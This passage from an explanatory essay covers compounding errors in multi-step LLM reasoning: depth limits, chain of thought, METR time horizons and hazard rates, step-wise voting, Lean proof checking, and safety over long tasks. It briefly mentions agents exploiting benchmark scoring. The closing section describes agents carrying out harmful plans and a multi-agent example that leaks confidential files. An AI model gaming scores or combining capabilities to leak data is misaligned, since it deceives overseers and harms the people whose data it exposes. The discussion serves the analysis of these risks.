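Meaningless extra text also helped. When the prompt ended with the numbers from 1 to 300, Gemini's accuracy rose from 46% to 60% on two steps and from 18% to 34% on three. This is consistent with the theory, because extra tokens give a network more positions at which to work in parallel but don't add layers. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a fixed-depth transformer stays within TC⁰ even when the number of such tokens grows as a power of the input length.

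Greenblatt's results are from January 2026, so they do not show how many steps the models of late 2026 can manage. The improvement since GPT-4 means that the limit in practice was well below what the architecture allows.

### What writing the steps down changes

Once a model writes down a result, all its layers can work on it again. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes this as resetting the result's depth to zero. A transformer that writes down the order of the cups after each shuffle only has to work out one shuffle at a time.

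The number of written steps has to grow fast enough with the problem. If it grows only logarithmically with the input length, the transformer remains within TC⁰, as Merrill and Sabharwal show. If it can grow as any fixed power of the input length, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, according to the results that Kolaitis and Sengupta survey. This theorem assumes an idealised form of attention and again shows only that suitable weights exist. Chen and colleagues prove a smaller advantage without relying on any conjecture. They show that one layer with written steps can solve their chain of lookups, which a small network of *L* layers cannot solve without writing steps.

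He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, trained four-layer transformers on a version of the shuffling task with 60 possible answers. The networks that wrote out each intermediate result solved series of every length tested, up to 128. When the researchers erased those results before the final answer, accuracy fell to chance. The paper proves that this must happen on long enough inputs, however the network was trained, if shallow circuits can do no better than chance on the task. That condition can hold only if TC⁰ ≠ NC¹.

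The accuracy of reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters also fell by 52 to 82 percentage points on two sets of mathematics problems when the researchers erased the models' reasoning. This is weaker evidence that the problems require written steps, because nobody knows how well a shallow circuit could do on them, and a model trained to use its own reasoning may perform badly without it. Shuffling the sentences of the reasoning did not reduce accuracy. A finished chain of thought often states the answer, so the model may only have to find it there.

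Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning in Multi-Hop QA*, argue that even a written response has a limit. By "single-pass" they mean one response, including its reasoning. Let β be the uncertainty about the answer, in bits, once the question and its context are known, and let *C* be the information in the response. If all the possible answers are about equally likely, then:

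```
accuracy ≤ (C + 1) / β
```

They then assume that β = β₀ + α*L*γ^(*h*−1), where *L* is now the length of the context, *h* is the number of steps, and β₀, α and γ are constants. If γ is above 1, β soon exceeds *C* as steps are added, and accuracy falls sharply, in what they call a cliff.

The inequality is sound, but the assumed formula does not follow from it. If the context determines the answer, no uncertainty remains and β is zero, however many steps it takes to find the answer. Even a choice between 1,000 equally likely names involves only 10 bits. Wan and colleagues report that two Qwen3 models followed their predicted curves, but the curves have so many adjustable constants that a good fit is weak evidence about the cause. Splitting questions into separate calls did improve accuracy, but shorter prompts and simpler questions could also explain the improvement.

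When a model writes out its steps, it can make an error at each one. Writing still helps on the three-fact questions. A model that recalls each fact with 99% accuracy would answer 97% of them correctly in writing, compared with Gemini's 34% without it. For 1,000 shuffles, Merrill and Sabharwal's construction needs one pass through 45 layers, while the written method needs 1,000 correct results in a row. At 99.9% accuracy per result, all 1,000 would be correct only 37% of the time.

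## Do AI agents on long tasks fail at a constant rate?

Researchers measure the length of tasks such as fixing a software bug by how long they take a skilled person. Unlike in a Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the number of steps isn't known in advance, because an agent chooses its own route to a fix.

The *hazard rate* is the chance of failing in the next stretch of a task, given no failure so far. It corresponds to the per-step error rate, except that task length is measured in minutes of human work instead of steps. If the hazard rate is constant, the *p*ⁿ formula applies to agents too.

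### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known measurements come from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. An agent's *time horizon* is the task length, in human expert time, at which METR predicts the agent will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and measures each task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times. If a task has no reliable human time, METR uses an expert's estimate or the time a tester took.

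The agent then attempts each task several times, typically six or eight. A program marks each run as a pass or a fail, and reviewers look for runs in which the agent exploited the scoring. As METR explains in a 2026 analysis of its modelling choices, it then fits a logistic curve to each agent's results:

```
success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)
80% horizon  = h · (1/4)^(1/β)
```

Here *t* is the human time for a task, *h* is the agent's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The best agent in METR's first study, in March 2025, was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Those two horizons give a β of about 1, so the curve predicts that the agent succeeds on a third of two-hour tasks.

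A two-hour time horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. METR does not count work that splits easily into independent pieces as one long task. It would treat a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem. The time horizon is therefore closer to a measure of depth than of width, although METR does not count the dependent steps.

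### The November 2026 update

By early 2026 the best agents were close to the limits of METR's test suite, which had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recounts predicting in January that the longest 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR later warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

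METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, presumably at the usual 50% success rate. The horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, compared with every seven months in the first study.

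The new figures are also limited, because most of the human times in the new suite are estimates and only a few tasks test judgment. In one of those tasks, models had to design an evaluation that METR could use in its research. METR's staff found none of the designs good enough. However, they rated the work of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while all models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar".

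The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon would become 17 or 92 hours.

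### A half-life for agents

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) suggests a simpler description of METR's first results, in which each agent has a roughly constant chance of failing for each minute of work the task would take a human. The agent's success rate then falls exponentially with task length, and its 50% horizon is its half-life. An agent that succeeds on half of one-hour tasks would succeed on 25% of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks. This would explain why an agent that can often do a day's work succeeds less often at two days' work.

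The proposal also implies that the horizon at an 80% success rate should be about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh, and the 99% horizon about one seventieth. If the horizon doubles every seven months, agents would go from completing tasks of a given length half the time to completing them 99% of the time in about four years.

Ord found that this curve fitted METR's data about as well as the logistic curve, even though it has only one adjustable number per agent instead of two. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents were poor at recovering from mistakes.

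Some figures fit a constant failure rate less well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was a quarter of its 50% horizon, which Ord considered close enough to the predicted third given the noise. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's figures for GPT-5, an 80% horizon of 25 minutes and a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, which give a ratio of 0.18.

The people METR tested deviated further from a constant failure rate. They succeeded on about half of 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of 12-hour tasks, where a constant rate predicts 0.4%. (Ord's essay gives 6.25% because it halves the success rate each time the task length doubles, instead of squaring it.) Ord suggested that people might be better at repairing earlier mistakes, or that the curve might look flatter because it combines people of different ability.

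### A hazard rate that seems to fall

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long patients or machines survive. It adds a shape parameter, *k*, to the constant-rate formula:

```
success rate = 2^(−(t/h)^k)
```

The hazard rate is constant when *k* = 1, rises when *k* is above 1, as it does for a machine that wears out, and falls when *k* is below 1. The estimates for AI agents clustered around 0.6 and were significantly below 1 for every model, while the estimate for people was about 0.37. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted in February that the constant-rate hypothesis was probably wrong. The significant estimates of *k* are stronger evidence for this than a better fit alone, because a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well.

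The table compares agents that each succeed on half of one-hour tasks. The last column uses METR's logistic curve with β = 1, the value for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| Length of task | Constant rate | Weibull, *k* = 0.6 | Weibull, *k* = 0.37 | Logistic, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 84% | 74% | 66% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 35% | 41% | 33% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% | 31% | 20% |
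| 8 hours | 0.4% | 9% | 22% | 11% |

A lower *k* means better results on tasks longer than the 50% horizon and worse results on shorter ones. The last column shows that METR's curve for Claude 3.7 Sonnet already implied a falling hazard rate.

According to Ord, *k* changed little as models improved. Newer models had a lower hazard rate at every length, but the rate fell with length in much the same way as it did for older models. Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was unusually long relative to its ordinary 80% horizon, which should have given it a lower, more human-like *k*. Its estimated *k* was similar to those of other agents, however, and Ord thinks noise may be responsible.

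OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which measures how well coding agents handle the company's own research, shows the same pattern. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October the agents completed, without human help, 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks. If the hazard rate were constant, doubling the task length would square the success rate, giving 21% for the longer tasks. In March, the agents completed 23% of the shorter tasks and 13% of the longer ones, for which a constant rate predicts 5%.

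OpenAI's agents did worse on short tasks than a constant failure rate predicts. They had a 46% success rate on tasks of about three hours, so at a constant failure rate they should have reached 80% on tasks of around 50 minutes. Faisal reports that the writer Ramez Naam, after an adjustment, put the task length for 80% success at only 16 minutes.

### Do agents become more reliable as they proceed?

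METR's curves are based only on whether an agent passed each whole task, not on when it went wrong during a run, so the success rates at one hour and at two hours come from different tasks. The curves therefore don't show that an agent becomes less likely to fail the longer it has worked, perhaps because it has understood the task by then, although the title of Ord's second essay can encourage that reading.

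A mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same curve with no change during any run. Suppose half the tasks have a constant hazard rate of 0.1 per hour and the other half a constant rate of 2 per hour:

| Length of task | Easy half | Hard half | All tasks | Constant rate fitted at 1 hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% | 14% | 52% | 52% |
| 2 hours | 82% | 2% | 42% | 27% |
| 4 hours | 67% | 0.03% | 34% | 7% |

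The hazard rates for easy and hard tasks are each constant, but the rate calculated from the column for all tasks falls from 1.05 per hour at the start to 0.35 after one hour and 0.14 after two. It falls because most attempts on hard tasks fail early, so 87% of the attempts that survive the first hour are on easy tasks. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 essay, noting that a constant rate could hold for every task without being visible in the average.

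There is good evidence that tasks of similar length differ this much. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to GPT-5's 50% horizon, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. If every task had a 50% chance of success and METR ran each one six times, only 3% would give six identical results. In the mixture above, about 60% of two-hour tasks would do so. OpenAI's figures also vary by type of work. Its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs a trained model for its users.

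These differences do not prove that the rate within each task is constant. It could even rise, as self-conditioning would cause, and still appear to fall in the average. Suppose the hazard rate in both halves of the example rose by 15% with each doubling of the time spent on a task. Overall success would be 52% at one hour and 40% at two, still far above the 27% that a constant rate predicts at two hours. The Weibull results are therefore compatible with agents becoming more reliable, less reliable, or neither as they proceed.

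The lower *k* for people may have a similar cause. Each AI curve describes one model, but the human curve combines people of different ability as well as tasks of different difficulty. METR (2026) notes that some people also failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. If such failures occurred on short tasks, they would lower *k* further.

### What an hour of human work measures

The time a task takes a person doesn't measure how many steps it has, since an hour may contain fifty routine edits or one difficult idea. An agent may also find either easier than a person does. METR found that time horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks, partly because models perceived the screen poorly. OpenAI found no correlation between a model's success rate on another set of software jobs and the jobs' prices, which should roughly track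 the hours they take.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) tested how closely the time a task takes people matches its difficulty for AI, using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty was nearly flat for tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, and rose steadily outside that range. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A hazard rate per human minute would seem to drop close to zero between 2 and 30 minutes, regardless of what happened during the agents' runs.

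Errors in the human times also distort the curve. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of 4. These errors mix short tasks with long ones, which makes success appear to fall more gradually with task length than it does and probably lowers *k*.

Longer tasks are also harder for reasons other than the number of steps. A week-long project may require a better design or rarer knowledge than a one-hour task. This should make the apparent hazard rate rise with task length, which may hide part of the other effects. To separate these effects, researchers could extend the same task by known amounts without making its parts harder, as they did with the lookup-and-add task, or record when each run became impossible to rescue.

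Benchmark tasks also differ from ordinary work. METR's earlier tasks were self-contained and had clear success criteria that a program could check. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's results are 33 times longer than those OpenAI's agents achieved on internal work and 41 times longer than those Google's achieved. The exact ratios are uncertain because the comparison depends on converting scores from a different index into time horizons. Impossible or badly specified tasks could also explain some of the gap, since an agent cannot reach 80% success at any task length if more than a fifth of its tasks are impossible.

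### The unknown 99% horizon

The choice of curve matters most for the many uses that need success rates far above 50% or 80%. Hamilton's Weibull curve and METR's logistic curve fit the data about equally well, with the logistic slightly ahead, but Ord reports that the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth as long as the logistic's. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because it seems more plausible before considering the data, but warns that these horizons are "deeply uncertain".

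METR's own comparison of several curves supports the warning. METR fitted each curve with some groups of related tasks left out, then used it to predict the missing results. A logistic curve with the same steepness for every model predicted best, while the Weibull, the standard logistic and several others were about equally good. For Claude Opus 4.6, reasonable methods gave 50% horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5 and 80% horizons that differed by a factor of 2.

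Failures on very easy tasks cause much of the trouble. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on tasks that take a person a few seconds, but models occasionally fail them, and fitting those failures flattens the whole curve. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours.

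One of METR's alternative curves assumes that a model fails at least one task in 200, however short the tasks are. This curve predicted the missing results about as well as the standard curve. If its assumption is right, the model has no 99.9% horizon, because it completes even the shortest tasks only 99.5% of the time.

METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths. That is close to the statistical minimum, because an agent would have to pass all 300 to show with 95% confidence that its failure rate was below 1%. The share of faulty tasks would also have to be far below 1%. If design mistakes made 2% of the tasks impossible, even a perfect agent would score 98%, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero.

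## Can checking and training stop errors from compounding?

A model that gets 1% of its steps wrong can still finish a very long task if something catches each error before the next step builds on it. Computers rely on the same principle. Bits in memory and on communication lines regularly flip, and error-correcting codes restore them.

### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, applied this idea to the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Their system, MAKER, sends each move to a fresh call of GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without built-in reasoning. The prompt contains the rule for choosing moves, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model replies with the next move and the resulting position, which go into the next prompt. The prompt never includes a longer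 history, so a long record of mistakes cannot build up and cause self-conditioning.

MAKER asks for each move several times and accepts an answer once it is *k* votes ahead of every other. To see why this works, suppose each vote is independently right with probability *p*, and all wrong votes go to a single rival. If the right answer wins after *w* wrong votes, it has *w* + *k* votes of its own, and that series of votes has probability *p*^(*w*+*k*) · (1 − *p*)^*w*. Swapping every vote gives a series that the rival wins, with probability *p*^*w* · (1 − *p*)^(*w*+*k*). The winning series is more likely than its mirror image by a factor of (*p*/(1 − *p*))^*k*, whatever *w* is. The right answer's total chance of winning exceeds the rival's by the same factor, and one of them must win eventually, so:

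```
chance that one step is right    = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)
chance that all s steps are right = (1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k))^s
```

The table shows the result when *p* is 0.99.

| Required lead *k* | Error rate per step | Success over 1,000 steps | Over 1 million steps | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | under 0.01% | practically 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 90% | practically 0 | 2.04 |
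| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 99.9% | 36% | 3.06 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | over 99.99% | 99% | 4.08 |

Raising the required lead by one takes about one more vote per step and makes errors 99 times rarer. A task 99 times as long therefore needs only one more vote of lead. In general, the required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps.

Voting takes this little compute only if it happens at every step. At 99% accuracy per move, a complete 1,000-move solution is right about once in 23,000 attempts, so a vote on complete solutions would typically need tens of thousands of them before two correct ones agreed.

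GPT-4.1 mini made roughly one error in 1,000 moves when its answers were short. With *k* = 3, MAKER got all 1,048,575 moves right. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a stronger model, but it wrote out the whole list of moves itself, and Raju and Netrapalli's fitted accuracy curve for it drops to 50% at about 130 moves.

The researchers supplied both the strategy and the division into steps, so the model only had to carry out the plan. They also tried a version in which models propose the division into steps and vote on it, and they report promising early results on multiplying large numbers.

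### When the votes agree on a mistake

The formula assumes that errors on different votes are independent. If a model gets a particular step right only 40% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the rest of the time, voting lowers its accuracy on that step to 23% with a lead of 3 and to 2% with a lead of 10, and one such step is enough to make a million-step task fail.

Meyerson and colleagues found signs of this problem. If errors had been independent, the first two votes would both have been wrong on only one or two of the million steps. Both were wrong much more often when the system accepted long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. Answers over about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, and bad formatting often accompanied confused reasoning. MAKER therefore discards both kinds of answer and generates a new one, a method called *red-flagging*. This removed some of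 the repeated errors, though one step still took 18 rounds of voting.

Such steps are hard to find in advance. Before the full run, the researchers tested 10,000 random steps twice, and no step went wrong both times. But if ten of the million steps had been of this kind, a sample of that size would have had about a 90% chance of missing all ten.

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found hopeless steps in Checker Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of checkers swap places. They gave models the solution strategy and isolated each move, as in MAKER. The models got most moves right almost every time but got a few wrong more than half the time. On these steps, o4-mini usually chose the right move but then miscopied the board, for example by dropping a checker from a long row of identical ones.

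The table gives GPT-5.2's success rates. Voting used a lead of 3.

| Checkers of each colour | Moves | Isolated steps | With voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| 17 | 323 | 0% | 0% | 80% |

Voting succeeded at 14 and 16 checkers but mostly failed at 13, 15 and 17, so the length of the puzzle cannot be the main cause of failure. The outcome depended on whether the solution passed through a position that this model handled badly. Different models failed on largely different positions, which suggests that errors would be more independent in a vote among several models.

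LEAD, the method Pushkin and Abbé propose, first samples the model's next move several times. If all the samples agree, it accepts that move. If they don't, the model writes out the next eight moves, starting both from the current position and from the one before it. LEAD keeps only the sequences that match the moves already made, and counts how often each move appears at the disputed step. This works because the same step can be easier to get right when the model starts from an earlier position. On the hardest step with 15 checkers, GPT-5.2 was right 50% of the time when asked for the step directly, 74% when it started one move earlier and 100% when it started two moves earlier.

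With 13 checkers, o4-mini used about 7 million tokens per solution with LEAD and 1.5 million with ordinary voting. LEAD also depends on disagreement between answers to trigger its extra work. On the largest puzzles for GPT-5.2 and a Qwen model, the first answers were often unanimous and wrong, so the researchers had to raise the number of initial votes to 70, which still wouldn't catch a mistake that a model makes every time.

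Isolating the steps has another drawback, because once a wrong position gets through, later prompts contain little that contradicts it. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning*, measured a similar effect in models that predict how a simulated company will develop. They added a false loss of $5,000 a week to the company's description. When each prediction became the input to the next call, this lowered scores by an average of 11.1 points out of 100. A model that listed all the changes in a single response lost only 1.7 points. Training accounts for part of that difference, because the single-response model had lost 5.4 points at an earlier stage.

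### A checker that does not vote

Voting treats agreement as evidence of correctness. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes this kind of redundancy from a sound check, which never certifies a wrong result. The paper's theory covers sound checks but not debates between models, in which a message can be persuasive but wrong.

With a sound check, a system can find the right step even when it isn't the model's most common answer. If the model produces the right step 10% of the time, the system needs ten attempts on average, whereas a vote would usually settle on a common mistake. An imperfect check helps less. If a model is right on 99% of steps and the checker misses 1% of the wrong ones, about one accepted step in 10,000 is wrong. The chance of a flawless run then falls to 50% at about 6,900 steps, which is 100 times further than without the checker but far short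 of a million steps.

Proofs written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, get an unusually strong check. A small program called the kernel accepts a statement only if it follows by fixed rules from the axioms and from statements the kernel has already accepted. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written with Anthropic's model Claude. The hypothesis concerns where a particular function equals zero, which is closely tied to how the prime numbers are distributed.

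*The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* reports a proof of 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. If every line were an independent step and nothing checked them, even a 50% chance of a flawless proof would require an error rate of about one in 25 million lines. Because Lean's kernel checks the proof, a mistake leads to another attempt instead of spoiling the result. The finished proof contains none of the failed attempts, so we can't tell from it how often Claude made mistakes.

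Much of the proof's size comes from width rather than depth. The longest chain of files, each depending on the one before, has 203 files. At the average length of 99 lines, they would contain about 20,000 lines, roughly a thousandth of the total. That is still a long chain, and a false statement anywhere in it could undermine everything built on it.

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the Lean kernel checked every file and rejected none. A separately written checker accepted the whole proof in 28 minutes. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the result. Two of the checkers the communities used have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof, assuming that standard set theory is sound.

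The kernel confirms that a statement follows from the axioms, but people still have to confirm that it is the statement they wanted proved. The Riemann hypothesis was already defined in Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, and experts had examined the definition. Two independent tools then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. People therefore had to trust a short definition and several checking programs, but nobody had to read 17 million lines. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that OpenAI also put into Lean its September 2026 solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations of fluid flow.

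Even a perfect check of each step does not show which steps lead to a solution. The kernel accepts any valid statement, including useless ones, just as a Tower of Hanoi simulator accepts legal moves that shift a disk back and forth without getting closer to the goal.

### Practising parts or practising wholes

Training might reduce the need for checks by making models better at combining steps. According to He and colleagues, *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan et al., 2025) used reinforcement learning to teach language models to apply one text-editing function to the output of another.

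He and colleagues compared two ways of training Qwen3-4B on operations that change stored data, such as inserting an item into a list or deleting one. Some copies of the model trained on single operations, while others trained on whole series of operations and received a reward only if the final result was right. All copies trained for the same number of steps on problems of length 5 to 10. The researchers then tested them on lengths up to 30.

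Training on single operations improved performance on those operations but did little for series that mixed insertions and deletions, while training on whole series improved both. The gap was widest in branching tasks, where training on single operations hardly helped with whole tasks. The copies trained on series also got more practice, because a series contains more operations than a single-step problem. That can't explain the result on branching tasks, where performance on single operations had almost no room left to improve.

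Even after whole-task practice, accuracy on branching tasks fell sharply with length, and performance on tasks that needed unfamiliar skills improved only modestly. However, reinforcement learning extended to longer problems better than training the model to imitate worked solutions, which worked well only within the practised range.

### The coverage factor

He and colleagues explain the gap with a bound on the chance that a chain fails. Let ε be the model's average error rate on single-step practice problems. Then:

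```
chance that the chain fails ≤ C · ε

C = the largest value, over all situations, of
    (average number of times it occurs in a correct chain)
    / (its share of the single-step practice problems)
```

*C* is the *coverage factor*. Suppose a ten-step task always includes one deletion from a nearly empty list, but only 1% of practice problems are deletions of that kind. *C* is then at least 1/0.01 = 100. If *C* is exactly 100 and the average error rate is 0.1%, then under the bound, the chain can fail up to 10% of the time. It fails that often if all of the model's errors fall on those deletions, since the model then gets one in ten of them wrong.

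The factor is at least the number of steps, as long as the model has some chance of reaching every step without a mistake. If a situation in the chain never occurs during practice, the bound gives no guarantee. This happens in branching tasks, where the model has to choose among several operations that are ready at once, because practice on single operations never includes that choice.

A simple example proves that the dependence on length cannot be removed in general. A model has to insert the numbers 1 to 100 into a list, in order, and gets only the last insertion wrong. Its accuracy is 99% when the insertions are tested separately, but it fails the whole task every time, whereas the *p*ⁿ formula would predict 37% success. With longer lists, single-step accuracy can be arbitrarily close to 100% while the chain still always fails. Therefore, no guarantee based only on average single-step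 accuracy can hold for chains of every length. The example assumes that nothing repairs the last insertion, so it does not rule out a guarantee for a system with a reliable checker.

Training coverage also matters when a task is split into steps. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, prove that when a plan splits an unfamiliar task into familiar parts, the bound on the total error is the sum of the bounds for the parts, so one badly learned part can dominate it. They tested a small Llama model on seven-digit addition using two plans. One plan used only operations the model had practised, such as six-digit addition. The other included seven-digit additions as intermediate steps, and it did worse than having the model answer directly. Splitting a task can therefore reduce accuracy if the steps are no easier than the task.

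### When errors shrink by themselves

Some calculations stay accurate even if no one finds the mistakes. Suppose each step multiplies the existing error by *a* and adds a small new error *e*. The total error is then *e*(1 + *a* + *a*² + …). If *a* is 0.9, the total never exceeds 10*e*, no matter how many steps there are, but if *a* is 1.1, it reaches about 138,000*e* after 100 steps.

In *Quantifying the Stability of Multi-Step Reasoning via Error Amplification*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) prove a more general version for models whose outputs change smoothly with their inputs. A language model can draw on every earlier step, so they measure how strongly each step responds to each earlier one and add up the effects along every route from an early error to the answer. The sum can be large even when each response is weak, because the number of routes can grow faster than the effect along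 each route shrinks. For example, if every step passes on half of the error in each earlier step, the effect of one early error grows by 50% with each further step.

They also prove that a one-layer transformer can learn to keep errors bounded on two simple regression tasks. Each step in these tasks is a round of gradient descent, which moves an estimate closer to a target. Later steps therefore undo part of any earlier error. In many other tasks, later steps don't do this. In a running count, *a* is exactly 1, which is why the counts in Serval's experiment stayed wrong after 10 was added to one of them.

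Li and colleagues tried to reduce the sensitivity of real language models by training them on shortened solutions and coarsely rounding their weights during training. On seven tasks, a small Qwen model scored 1 to 5 percentage points higher than it did with the best alternative method. But when inputs to the five graph problems were 20% longer than in training, every method scored below 25%. The theoretical bound is also loose, at about 8 times the measured gap for the Qwen model and 100,000 to a million times the gap for two other models.

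### Which tasks reveal a wrong step

These remedies all need some way to recognise a mistake, unless the calculation shrinks its own errors. Voting uses disagreement between answers, which works only if the model is usually right. Lean checks proofs against fixed rules. Reinforcement learning needs a reliable test of at least the final result, but testing only the result does not show which step went wrong.

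| Task | What can reveal a mistake | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | The Lean kernel | A theorem that is not the one intended |
| Puzzle with fixed rules | A simulator | Legal moves that lead nowhere |
| Operations on stored data | A program that computes the right result | A wrong description of the task |
| Software | A compiler and tests | Errors on inputs that the tests leave out |
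| Research design | Expert review | Flaws that appear only when someone runs the study |

The checks get weaker and take more resources towards the bottom of the table. Checks on software fall in the middle, because an agent can run its program and see some of its mistakes, as the coding agents in ExeWorldBench could.

Checking individual steps also requires defining what makes a step wrong. Some failures contain no wrong step, as in the OpenAI incident, where only the sequence of actions as a whole was unacceptable.

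## Do behaviours that pass safety tests one at a time stay safe together?

Tests of single behaviours, such as whether an agent refuses a dangerous request or asks before deleting a file, can miss harm for two reasons. A rare violation has more chances to occur over a long task, and behaviours that are harmless alone can cause harm when combined.

### Why length hinders a harmful plan but threatens a safety property

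Errors can protect people from an agent that is trying to do something harmful. If every step of its plan has to work and it can't recover from mistakes, a longer plan is less likely to succeed.

Length has the opposite effect on a safety property, because each extra step is another chance to violate it. The table assumes that errors and violations are independent.

| Steps | Harmful plan succeeds (99.9% accuracy per step) | At least one violation (1 in 100,000 per step) |
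|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 1% |
| 10,000 | under 0.01% | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | practically 0 | 63% |

The protection in the middle column weakens as models improve. If errors become ten times rarer, a 1,000-step plan succeeds 90% of the time instead of 37%. The risk in the last column falls only if violations also become rarer, and they may not, because an agent can get better at its task without becoming more careful about side effects.

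Recovering from errors also helps an agent complete a harmful plan more than it helps the agent maintain a safety property. An agent can retry a failed step once it notices the failure, but it cannot take back a password it has leaked. A check therefore protects a safety property only if it stops a violation before the violation takes effect. A harmful plan that fails halfway may already have violated a safety property.

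### Features that work alone and conflict together

With enough single-step tests, a tester could measure a violation rate of one in 100,000, but no number of these tests would reveal a failure that occurs only when two conditions are present at once.

Telephone engineers call this problem feature interaction. Call waiting plays a tone when a second call arrives, while call forwarding can send that call to another number. Each feature works by itself, but a subscriber who has both has given the exchange incompatible instructions for the same call. Some interactions defeat a protection. Suppose a household blocks outgoing calls to a certain number, and someone there rings a friend whose phone forwards calls to that number. The call may then reach the blocked number, even though both features worked as designed.

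An *interaction failure* occurs only when two or more conditions are present together. Its *interaction order* is the smallest number of conditions that together trigger it, which is two in both telephone examples.

### A counterexample with three capabilities

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves that safe parts can make an unsafe whole. The proof needs only three capabilities, one of them forbidden, and one rule:

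```
rule: u1 and u2 together give f (forbidden)

agent A has u1       can reach u1            safe
agent B has u2       can reach u2            safe
A and B together     can reach u1, u2, f     unsafe
```

For example, u1 could be reading confidential files, u2 sending email to outsiders, and f leaking the files. In Spera's framework, a set of capabilities is safe if repeatedly applying the rules never produces a forbidden capability. The counterexample depends on the rule requiring both u1 and u2. If every rule had a single prerequisite, anything two agents could reach together would already be reachable by one of them alone.

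Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is not new and that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades. Spera also has a commercial interest, since a provisional patent covers the paper's methods.

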